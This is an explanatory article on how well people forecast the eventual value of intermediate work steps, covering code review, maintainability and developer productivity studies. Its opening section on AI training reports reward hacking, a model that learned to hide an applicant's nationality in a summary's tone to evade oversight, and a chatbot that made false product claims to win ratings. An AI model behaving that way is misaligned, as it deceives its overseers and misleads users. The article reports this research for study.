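# How accurately people judge the long-run value of intermediate steps

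## What does judging a step's long-run value mean, and how is accuracy measured?

The long-run value of an intermediate step is the success one can expect at the end of a piece of work, given that step and everything done before it. Programmers guess at this value when they approve a colleague's change to a program, and funders do so when they read a research proposal. They usually judge by inspection, which means reading the work without running it, continuing it or waiting for the result. The judgment's horizon is the time or further work needed before the outcome is known, which may be minutes for a line of algebra and decades for a research programme. The accuracy of these guesses matters wherever people must choose before they know the outcome. It has also become a practical question in artificial intelligence, because some training methods reward a model for steps that an overseer expects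 to contribute to later success.

Where success is a yes-or-no matter, long-run value is a probability. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, define it for a solution written out step by step:

q = Pr(final answer is correct | the problem and the steps so far)

A model can estimate q by writing N continuations from the unfinished solution. The estimate is K/N, where K is the number of continuations that reach the right answer. Li and colleagues used training data with N = 16, which still gives a rough estimate. For a step with an even chance of success, 16 continuations will produce between six and ten successes only about four times in five.

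In human work, we can rarely observe the value of a single step. A company is founded only once, so we see whether it survived but not the value of any one decision, and a company can easily fail after a sound decision. Studies therefore have to pool many judgments. A step's value also depends on who continues the work. A clever first step in a proof may help a strong mathematician a great deal but not help a beginner at all.

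A step's long-run value is different from whether it is correct, well made or liked. A step can be correct and lead nowhere, a distinction that *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) draws for mathematics. It can be well made but useless, like tidy software for a feature that nobody turns out to need. People can also like a step that doesn't help them. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), online participants shopped with different versions of a chatbot, one of which the researchers had trained to win high ratings at the end of the conversation. Shoppers rated that version 3.74 out of 5 immediately afterwards, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met their needs. Their outcomes averaged −0.16, where −1 means buying something unsuitable, 0 buying nothing and 1 buying the cheapest suitable product. Their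 immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with these outcomes.

### Why AI researchers ask

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Ordinarily, reward from the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps. The model can then learn reward hacking, which means collecting reward in ways its designers would reject if they understood them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, studies hacks that take several steps. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy.

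MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the training favours the action *a*, in situation *s*, that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the expected sum of later rewards in place of rᴬ. Under MONA later rewards do not count towards the choice, so the model has no incentive to prepare the ground for a hack, and it learns to plan ahead only in ways whose point the overseer can see. (Strictly, rᴬ measures a gain in prospects and long-run value measures their level. For rival steps from the same position this makes no difference, since both put them in the same order.)

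The overseer's foresight therefore limits what the model can learn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that one-step training yields an optimal policy if the overseer has ideal foresight, meaning that approval equals the future reward the best possible policy would collect. If approval instead reflects the future reward an expert would collect, the model does at least as well as the expert. But this training can keep the model from learning good actions that the overseer fails to recognize. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by foresight would probably not have approved it, so a program trained with MONA would have had little chance of learning it.

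It is unclear how much foresight is enough. In a toy grid puzzle, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval signal, and the model trained one step at a time did the task less consistently as the noise grew. Letting it optimise over somewhat more steps restored good performance without hacking, even with large noise. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval signal in the same puzzle with a learned one. The best run showed no hacking, but the model did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect foresight. Heath's training runs were also far shorter, so the gap does not isolate the effect of weak foresight.

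An overseer could wait to see a step's outcome instead of predicting its value. Farquhar and colleagues tried something close to this in a loan-approval task, where a model summarised an application and was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality. When approval was based on letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, the model in training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. Liang and colleagues still favour judging by outcomes. They show evaluators a simulated result before asking for a rating, and shoppers using a chatbot trained that way averaged 0.43, compared with −0.16 for the other group. Farquhar and colleagues respond that hindsight addresses flattery within a single step but still allows hacks that span several steps. The disagreement depends partly on how well people can foresee value, which the MONA experiments did not test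 because none of them used human overseers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose that 90 of 100 steps succeed, a base rate of 90%. A judge who approves every step is 90% accurate but gives no information about which steps will fail. A more selective judge approves 81 of the 90 successes and rejects 5 of the 10 failures, for an accuracy of 86%. The selective judge scores lower on raw accuracy despite catching half of the failures that the first judge approves.

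Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement one would expect from two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of yes and no, then

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

For the judge who approves everything, pₑ is 0.90, the same as p, so κ is 0. The selective judge approves 86 steps, so pₑ = 0.86 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.788, and κ = (0.86 − 0.788) / (1 − 0.788) ≈ 0.34. Martin Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* includes a rule of thumb that labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "good", though Bland warns that what counts as good depends on the use. When judges choose between two options and chance is 50%, being right 60% of the time gives a κ of only 0.2.

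Kappa has a drawback too, because it varies with the base rate. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the example of two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Almost all the agreed ratings were "yes", and κ was 0.18. When the data were rebalanced so that about half the agreed ratings were "no", with the same 53 agreements, κ rose to 0.77. So a low kappa in a field where nearly everything succeeds, or nearly everything fails, does not by itself show poor judgment. Kappa also can't be used alone to decide whether a judge is worth having, because that depends on how much harm failures do. The selective judge rejected nine good steps to stop five bad ones, which is worthwhile only if failures are harmful enough to justify losing the good steps.

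Many studies collect ratings on a scale and report their correlation with outcomes, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. If ratings and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a judge whose ratings correlate 0.3 with outcomes will pick the better of two random steps about 60% of the time. Overrating every step by the same amount does not change a judge's correlation.

### Calibration and the Brier score

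When people give their judgments as probabilities, accuracy also depends on the level of those probabilities. A judge is calibrated if about 70% of the steps given a 70% chance of success do succeed, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is a weak standard. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a weather forecaster who states the base rate every day and is therefore calibrated, but whose forecasts don't help people tell one day from another.

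The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against interpreting the score on its own. If 90% of cases succeed, someone who always says "90%" scores 0.09, which looks excellent even though the forecasts don't distinguish one case from another. In Hoessly's simulations, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, even someone who knew every probability exactly would score about 0.167, because individual outcomes still depend on luck.

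*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out how the score splits into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and actual success rates. Resolution measures how well the judge sorts steps into groups whose success rates differ from the base rate. Uncertainty, which the judge cannot change, is the base rate times one minus the base rate. The two judges from the worked example compare as follows.

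| Judge | Accuracy | κ | Brier score if verdicts mean 100% or 0% | Brier score if verdicts mean the actual success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 90% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Selective | 86% | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.079 |

Steps that the selective judge approved succeeded 94% of the time, but rejected steps still succeeded 64% of the time. Given the same verdicts, someone who treats a rejected step as having a 64% chance of success does better than with no judge, while someone who assumes it will fail does worse, because that estimate is poorly calibrated.

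### Reliability, validity and cues

Reliability is how closely judges agree with one another, or with themselves when they repeat a judgment. Validity is how closely their judgments match outcomes. Kappa and correlation can measure either, so it helps to check whether a study reports reliability or validity, especially since data on agreement among judges are much easier to collect than data on outcomes.

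Low reliability puts a ceiling on validity. Think of each rating as a part that the judges share plus random error. Random error cannot track the outcome, so whatever validity a rating has must come through the shared part. The correlation between judgments and outcomes therefore cannot exceed

√(reliability of the judgments × reliability of the outcome measure)

If a judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.3 and the outcome is measured perfectly, the ratings can correlate with the outcome at no more than √0.3, or about 0.55, which is enough to pick the better of two steps about 68% of the time. If the outcome measure has a reliability of only 0.5, the maximum drops to 0.39. This limit applies to a typical single judge whose errors are random. Averaging several judges raises it, and one outstanding judge in a poor panel may exceed it. High reliability doesn't guarantee accuracy, because judges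 who all favour long proposals will agree closely with one another whether or not length is related to success.

Length, in that case, is a cue, which is a visible feature that judges use to infer value they can't see directly. Clear prose, a confident tone and a famous name are also cues. A cue's validity is how strongly it is actually related to the outcome, and judges go wrong when they rely on a cue more or less than its validity warrants. Relying on cues is not in itself a mistake, since someone who judges by inspection has little else to go on. But a cue's validity can change, particularly once people or models learn which cues win approval. In the shopping experiment, a chatbot's statement that a television had the required resolution should have been a good cue, but training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot that made such statements falsely.

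### Traps in the evidence

Outcomes are often known only for work that somebody approved. Funders see what became of the projects they funded but rarely what became of those they rejected. In the worked example, an observer would see the selective judge's 86 approvals, 81 of them successful, but would never learn of the nine good steps the judge rejected. Statisticians call the resulting distortion range restriction, because the approved cases cover only a narrow band of the original ratings. For example, if ratings correlate 0.5 with outcomes across all candidates and only the top fifth by rating go ahead, the correlation within that fifth falls to about 0.26 (again assuming bell curves). A weak correlation among funded grants or accepted papers can therefore occur even when judgment over the whole pool is fairly good.

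Hindsight bias also distorts the record, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was and to misremember what they expected. Move 37 looks brilliant to anyone who knows that AlphaGo won, but that doesn't show what an overseer could have seen during the game. Researchers can guard against this by recording judgments before the outcome or by keeping the outcome from the judges.

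Finally, a judgment can affect the outcome it predicts. A project that reviewers rate highly gets money, staff and time, and may succeed because of them, while a project they rate poorly may fail for lack of them. The reviewers then look more accurate than they were. A warning that a design will fail can instead look wrong because it led someone to repair the design. The clearest evidence comes from studies in which the judgment had no influence on what happened next, either because nobody acted on it or because the researchers assigned the next step at random.

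## Can code reviewers tell which changes will hold up?

In most software teams, a programmer who wants to change a shared program first shows the proposed change, called a pull request, to a colleague, who approves it or asks for revisions. After approval, someone merges the change into the program. Teams record these verdicts and what later happens to the code, so code review should be a good place to compare judgments with outcomes. But much of the research is based on counts of what reviewers comment on, not on what happened to the code they approved.

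A reviewer initially sees only part of the program. CodeFlow, a review tool that Microsoft's programmers use, lists the changed files, shows the author's description and highlights the altered lines. The rest of the program may run to millions of lines, and the reviewer has to know it already or look it up. Some reviewers run the changed code, but reviewers mostly judge changes by reading them. A reviewer who approves a change is predicting that it works now and that later programmers will be able to work with it.

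### What reviewers find

Reviewers object more often to code that is hard to maintain than to code that is wrong. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) sorted 388 defects from nine reviews at an engineering-software company and 371 from 23 reviews by students. They called a defect functional if it might make the program fail when run. Evolvability defects, such as uninformative variable names, make code harder to understand, change or extend, more error-prone, or less compliant with standards. Excluding false alarms, evolvability defects made up 77% of the findings at the company and 85% among the students. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two projects.

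This doesn't show that reviewers are bad at finding functional faults. Authors at the company had already tried out their code before the review, which would have removed many obvious failures. Mäntylä and Lassenius also counted as a defect whatever the review team agreed was one, and they did not follow the code afterwards. Their figures therefore describe what reviewers object to, but not how often the objections were right. (Whether awkward code really costs more to change later is a separate question.)

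In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% of each group said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. But when Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 comments from real reviews, only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer code or the removal of unused code. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logic errors, and only five concerned security.

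Bacchelli and Bird think the main reason is that reviewers often don't understand the change well enough. Programmers in the survey rated finding defects as the review goal that requires the most understanding. 82% said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper. One senior developer recalled reviewers who commented on formatting but missed security problems. Reviewers can see formatting in the changed lines, but they may miss a security hole because it depends on code they never open.

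In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security vulnerabilities. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced ones were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that they differed partly in how readily they reported a problem, not only in how well they could tell safe code from unsafe. Security is a hard case, though, because a vulnerable program can behave normally until somebody attacks it.

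Other researchers have worked backwards from security defects in Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops. They collected 516 reviews that caught a defect and 374 that let one through. Because they chose the reviews by outcome, these counts don't show what share of defects reviewers miss.

### Maintainers against automated tests

The results of automated tests on a change often differ from a reviewer's judgement. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark uses automated tests to determine whether a model's change solves the problem.

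METR recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a project. Two came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. In the main analysis, maintainers judged the changes that passed the tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejections. Maintainers were not told whether a person or a model had written a change, although the style may sometimes have revealed this. For each change, they either accepted it or asked for revisions, gave a reason, and rated how close it was to being ready to merge.

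For comparison, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted score was about 24 percentage points lower than the test score.

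Some rejections were about style or project conventions. In other cases, maintainers reported that the change broke other code or did not fix the problem. If they were right, they caught failures that the tests had missed. The choice of grader also greatly affects how capable a model appears. When graded by the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person about 50 minutes, but when graded by the maintainers, it had an even chance only at tasks that take about 8 minutes.

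The 68% is evidence of how reliable reviewers' approvals are. The projects had already approved all 47 changes, and a second review reversed nearly a third of those approvals. With so few changes, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its adjusted scores. Some reversals may reflect standards that have changed since the original decision.

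Readers also can't calculate a kappa from the 68%, because METR's sample included no changes that the projects had originally rejected. If the maintainers would now accept 68% of those rejected changes too, the two rounds of review would agree no better than chance. If they would accept only 20%, kappa would be 0.48 for an even mix of originally approved and rejected changes.

Most of the disagreement seems to be about finishing touches. On average, the maintainers rated the 47 human-written changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. But disagreement over finishing touches doesn't fully explain the gap for AI-written code. When METR counted every change rated above 80% as a pass, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

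METR's adjustment may somewhat overstate the share of AI-written changes that deserved merging. Dividing by 0.68 allows for good changes that a maintainer happens to reject, but not for poor changes that a maintainer happens to accept. However, the models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human authors usually revise their work after a review. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what the models could do.

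The review also differed somewhat from ordinary code review. Maintainers lacked the automated checks they normally have, although METR told them the changes had passed tests. The problems were old, so the maintainers may have recognised some of the human-written solutions. The changes were also small, with the human-written ones averaging about 17 lines, and larger changes might be much harder to judge.

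METR's study compares two kinds of grader but doesn't check either one's judgments against long-run outcomes. A maintainer who rejects a change as badly written expects it to cause trouble, but nobody merged the AI-written changes to find out whether they did. The 47 human-written changes do have a history, so one could check whether those the maintainers now reject needed more repairs than those they accept, but METR did not report this comparison.

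### What happens after approval

The simplest sign that an approved change has failed is a revert, which is a later change that undoes it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines reverts at a business-software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests using AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, output had doubled, human review had become much thinner, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

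| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Reverts came to make up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests as human reviewers looked at less of the code. If reviewers had been stopping many bad changes, we would expect that share to have risen. He and colleagues also checked for quick repairs. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same codebase than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

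The human reviews that disappeared may have been preventing few reverts. AI reviewers may also have caught what people no longer looked for, or the AI-written changes may have contained fewer serious faults. The data can't separate these explanations because nobody randomly assigned changes to close or light review.

Reverts may also be too crude a measure to show a difference. They are useful because teams record them anyway and developers decide on them after the code has been in use. But developers revert a change only when they notice a fault, trace it to that change and find undoing it easier than patching it. A design that makes every later feature harder to add will seldom lead to a revert. He et al. interpret their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

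He and colleagues measured what share of pull requests were reverts, and did not track whether each change was later undone. When output is growing fast, this method makes failure look rarer than it is, because some of this month's reverts undo work from earlier months, when there were fewer changes. Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times or so the earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

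Other findings that He and colleagues cite are mixed. Developers rewrite a larger share of code written by AI agents, but a controlled experiment found no disadvantage for programmers who later extended code written with AI help.

Even a complete record of later defects would leave out the faults that authors fixed after a reviewer's warning and the changes that reviewers rejected. A fairer test would record the reviewer's prediction, merge the change regardless and see whether defects appear, but few teams would risk this on a program that customers depend on.

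People sometimes treat the amount of merged code as a measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers, a conclusion that others at METR dispute. The calculation assumes that a line of new code is as good as a line of old code. Reviewers' approval is supposed to ensure this, but the evidence from reverts is too weak to confirm that it does.

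### Developers' judgments of their own speed

Random assignment gets around many of these problems. METR has used it to test how well developers judge the effect of AI tools on their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 developers and 246 tasks, in projects where the developers had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

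On average, then, the developers were wrong even about the direction of the effect, and doing the work barely changed their minds. One possible reason is that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Similarly, a reviewer never sees how the program would have fared without a change that was merged.

The slowdown in METR's first trial is probably out of date. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. It thinks AI was probably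 speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

Developers may be better at telling which tasks AI will help with than at judging how much it helps overall. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the second experiment and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. But METR's estimates are so uncertain that this six-point difference is only weak evidence.

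Developers' accounts of larger gains are hard to check. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to questions about how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR looked closely at seven people who had answered ten times or more on at least two questions. It could find public results of the AI-assisted work for only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

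## Can developers foresee which code will be costly to maintain?

When reviewers object to code, they are usually predicting that somebody will lose time over it later. Their concern is maintainability, which the standard ISO 25010 defines as how effectively and efficiently people can modify a system to correct, improve or adapt it. Technical debt is a shortcut that saves time now but makes later changes take more work. Code smells are signs of poor design, such as duplicated passages or a "God class", a unit of code that does too many jobs. A program full of smells may run perfectly well, and any extra work comes when somebody has to change it.

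### What counts as the outcome

To test a forecast of maintenance cost, researchers would need to know how long later changes took and how long the same changes would have taken in better code. Companies rarely record hours for each piece of code, and they almost never build the same program twice. So most researchers use a substitute. Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner (2021) report in *Human-level ordinal maintainability prediction based on static code metrics* that most earlier studies either predicted the number of changed lines or relied on a small group of experts.

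Both substitutes have problems. A study that uses experts' opinion as the outcome can't show whether the experts are right. The number of changed lines at least measures what happened later, but it is a poor guide to effort. A one-line repair in tangled code may take days, while an automatic renaming can alter hundreds of lines in seconds. Code that everyone is afraid to change will also look easy to maintain by this measure.

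### Four versions of one system

Simula Research Laboratory in Norway came unusually close to the ideal test. In 2003 it invited bids for a web-based system to track its research studies and hired four consultancies to build the system independently from the same specification. Two outside software engineers, one with more than 20 years' experience and one with 10, then assessed how maintainable each version was. In 2008 Simula replaced its web platform, so all four versions needed changes. It hired six professional developers to make the changes and recorded their hours and the defects they introduced.

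In *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability*, Yamashita and Counsell (2012) compared these results with the earlier assessments. Each developer had done three tasks on one version and then repeated them on another. The second round took about half as long as the first because the developers had learned the tasks and could reuse code. Yamashita and Counsell therefore counted only the first round, which left six projects, two each for systems A and C and one each for B and D.

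| System | Lines of code | Code smells | Expert 1's rank | Expert 2's rank | Mean hours | Mean defects (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,205 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 84 | 15 |
| B | 26,662 | 161 | 4 | 3 | 131 | 21 |
| C | 5,768 | 44 | 3 | 4 | 59 | 9.5 |
| D | 9,942 | 97 | 2 | 2 | 63 | 10 |

Yamashita and Counsell sorted the systems into three bands of maintainability. By their account, the experts rated A and D high, C medium and B low. C and D turned out to be high, A medium and B low. So the experts were right about B and D but overrated A and underrated C.

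In their abstract, Yamashita and Counsell call expert judgment the most accurate of the approaches they compared. Their own tables point the other way, with a kappa of 0.50 for the experts and 0.75 for a simple count of code smells. These figures aren't really kappas either. They are the raw shares of systems in the right band, two out of four and three out of four, with no correction for chance. For the experts, both sets of verdicts put two systems in the high band and one in each of the others, so unrelated verdicts would agree 37.5% of the time:

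κ = (0.50 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375) = 0.20

The same correction gives about 0.64 for the smell count. The experts' result also depends on the choice of expert. The bands follow the first expert, who put B last because of its size and complexity. The second put C last because its design was messy by the standards of object-oriented programming. If we band the second expert's ranking the same way, only D is in the right band and kappa is −0.20.

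The smell count did even better than its kappa suggests, since it put all four systems in the right order. A random ordering would do this once in 24 tries. But Yamashita and Counsell also tried a set of structural measures and the number of smells per line, so there was a fair chance that one of the methods would look good by luck. The count may also be little more than a measure of size, because larger programs tend to contain more smells. Ranking the systems by length alone would have put C first and B last, with only A and D the wrong way round. The number of smells per line did worse, ranking B as the best system when it was the most expensive to maintain.

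Six projects are too few to draw firm conclusions. The two developers who worked on A took 57 and 110 hours, a wider gap than the one between the averages for A and C. With a different pair of developers, A might have done about as well as C and D. B's poor result comes from only one developer, though it is consistent with the first expert's warning and with what the developer said about the system's complicated framework.

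The experts' written comments were better than their rankings. They said that C might be easy to change in small ways but that nobody could realistically extend it very far. The three tasks were a new way of fetching data, a new login and a customisable report. Two of them took about 26 hours each on average and the other about six. C's low cost on these tasks is consistent with the comment about small changes, but the project included no large extension that could have tested the comment about extending it further. This is presumably why Yamashita and Counsell still favour experts, who can say which kind of change a system will accommodate. But the experts were wrong about small changes to A, which they expected to be the best system for small extensions and which cost more than C or D.

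Interviews with the developers suggest what the experts overlooked. Yamashita and Moonen (2012), in *Do code smells reflect important maintainability aspects?*, compared the factors in the experts' assessments with what the developers talked about while working. The developers talked most often about whether the design was consistent. All six raised this, in a total of 27 statements, but it wasn't among the factors an earlier researcher had drawn from the experts' assessments. The developers' comments on consistency were positive for D but negative for A and C, so C may have been cheap to maintain mainly because it was small enough to learn quickly.

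### How far experts agree

The disagreement between Simula's two experts was not unusual. For *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020), Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner asked 70 professionals to rate Java classes, which are units of code that each filled one file in this study. The professionals used a four-point scale to rate their agreement with five statements, including "Overall, this code is maintainable". They supplied 1,976 ratings, and 519 classes received at least three valid ones.

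When two people rated the same class, they differed on at least one of the five statements 73.4% of the time, though a one-point difference was enough to count. In 17.2% of pairs, their answers differed by more than one point per statement on average, a serious disagreement on a four-point scale. Among colleagues at one company, such disagreements made up only 9.9% of pairs, so some of the disagreement may come from local habits or from familiarity with a type of software.

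Agreement seems to fall further when developers have to decide what to do. Yamashita and Counsell cite an experiment by Mäntylä in which evaluators agreed fairly well about whether simple code smells were present but poorly about whether to restructure the code. That decision is closer to judging long-run value, because restructuring is worthwhile only if it saves more work later than it takes now.

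Schnappinger and colleagues combined the ratings into a consensus, using an algorithm that gives more weight to raters who seem more reliable. In their 2021 paper, they trained models to predict expert ratings from measurements of the code, and the models did as well as an average human expert. The most useful measurements were simple, such as the lengths of a class and its methods (named blocks of code).

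These models could save a company the expense of a review, but they will repeat any mistakes the experts make. The experts also saw each class on its own, although much of the work of changing a class can come from other code that depends on it. Schnappinger and colleagues left the comparison with actual maintenance effort to later research.

### Predicting trouble in one's own work

Predicting problems should be easier for a developer who knows the next task than for an expert who must imagine every future change. Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2002), in *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills*, tested this on 54 software maintainers at a large Norwegian company. Once the maintainers understood their next task, but before they began designing or programming, an interviewer asked whether they knew how to solve it and urged them to say yes only if the risk of major unexpected problems was very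 low. After the task, they reported whether any such problems had occurred.

Of the 54 predictions, 31 were right, 10 were too optimistic and 13 were too pessimistic. Only 18 tasks ran into major problems, so somebody who always predicted a smooth task would have made 18 errors, compared with the maintainers' 23. Problems arose slightly less often in the tasks that maintainers felt sure about (10 of 33, or 30%) than in the others (8 of 21, or 38%), but this corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.08.

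Jørgensen and Sjøberg compared the maintainers with a rule that predicts trouble whenever a task involves at least 75 lines of code. The rule made 19 errors, and they describe it as outperforming the maintainers. But the comparison favors the rule, which used the actual size of the change, something nobody knew in advance. The rule also did slightly worse than always predicting no trouble. Missing a real problem may do more harm than a false alarm, though, and the rule missed eight problems while the maintainers missed ten.

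Experience didn't clearly improve predictions. Maintainers who predicted correctly had a median of 6 years in the job, compared with 5.5 for the overoptimistic and 7 for the overpessimistic, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit. People who had worked longer on a particular program tended to run into fewer problems with it, but they were no better at predicting when problems would occur.

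The most likely explanation is poor feedback. The maintainers learned whether a task had gone badly, but nobody reviewed the failed predictions with them to find out why they were wrong. They may also have had a reason to sound confident. In preliminary follow-up work, Jørgensen and Sjøberg found that other professionals thought confident maintainers were more knowledgeable, even when the less confident predictions were clearly more accurate.

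The outcome measure has two weaknesses. Each maintainer decided what counted as a "major unexpected problem", so the outcome wasn't fully independent of the judge. And some problems arose because customers changed their requirements, which nobody could have foreseen by reading the code.

### Code metrics and later changes

Code metrics are numbers calculated automatically from source code, such as its length, its number of branches or how deeply its conditions are nested. They are attractive because they take almost no effort to collect. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) cites research in which individual metrics correlated weakly at best with maintainability. Some critics argue that every metric is just an indirect measure of size, since longer code has more of everything and also gets changed more.

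Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the debate*, examined this objection using about 730,000 Java methods from 47 open-source projects. They looked at changes during each method's first two years and left out methods younger than that. For each project, they predicted the changes from method length alone, then added one other metric and checked whether the prediction improved.

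Considering other features of the code along with a method's length usually improved predictions of how much maintenance it would need. Adding a readability score, for instance, improved the fit for the number of revisions by at least 10% in more than four-fifths of the projects. This is a relative gain, so it could be small in absolute terms if length alone predicted little. The same score was nearly useless for methods longer than 32 lines. For one measure of how much the code changed, it improved the prediction in only four projects. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the readability formula, which was developed on snippets of at most 11 lines and rates almost all long methods as about equally unreadable.

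So metrics can improve on predictions based on length alone, provided that people use them on the kind of code for which they work. But Chowdhury and colleagues measured the number and size of edits, and they acknowledge that a rarely revised method may take more effort than one that developers revise often. Frequent edits might also mean that a method does something important. In most of the projects, the typical method had only one or two revisions, while a small minority had many more. A developer judging whether a shortcut will create much work later therefore has to predict whether anyone will need to change that code, as well as how hard the change would be.

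### Code written with AI

Predicting which code will be hard to maintain has become more pressing because AI assistants let developers produce code faster than anyone can study it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured the later maintenance effort directly. Developers first added a feature to a small Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then randomly assigned each of 75 other developers one of these solutions to extend, without AI or contact with its author.

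The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI help and 173 minutes for code written without it. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and the confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. Test coverage was the same in both groups. An automated code quality score and the developers' own sense of productivity were also the same within the margin of error.

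This is evidence against a very large penalty for AI-assisted code, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 developers at this stage but had 75, which gave them only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In a second analysis, they estimated a 76% probability that code from habitual AI users made the next developer faster, but this fell below 40% when they started from pessimistic assumptions. About half of the participants in the whole experiment interrupted their work, so many of the times are their own estimates.

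The quality score, CodeHealth, has a weakness that recalls Simula's system B. It averages over the whole program and gives longer files more weight. Borg and colleagues note that a larger program takes more effort to maintain, which this average can hide. One participant used AI to add 10,788 lines, mostly comments, tests and a large library, and received the second-highest score in that stage. CodeHealth is a product of CodeScene, the lead author's employer.

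The experiment covers a single extension of a small program, while technical debt is supposed to build up over many changes. Borg and colleagues describe a longer-term study by He et al. (2026), separate from the company study of reverts. He et al. estimated what happened in 806 GitHub projects after they adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool. Development sped up considerably, but code complexity and warnings from automated code checkers also rose substantially. He et al. conclude that the early gains tend to give way to a maintenance burden. However, warnings and complexity are only predictors of later cost, and the Simula systems showed that such measures can mislead when programs differ greatly in size.

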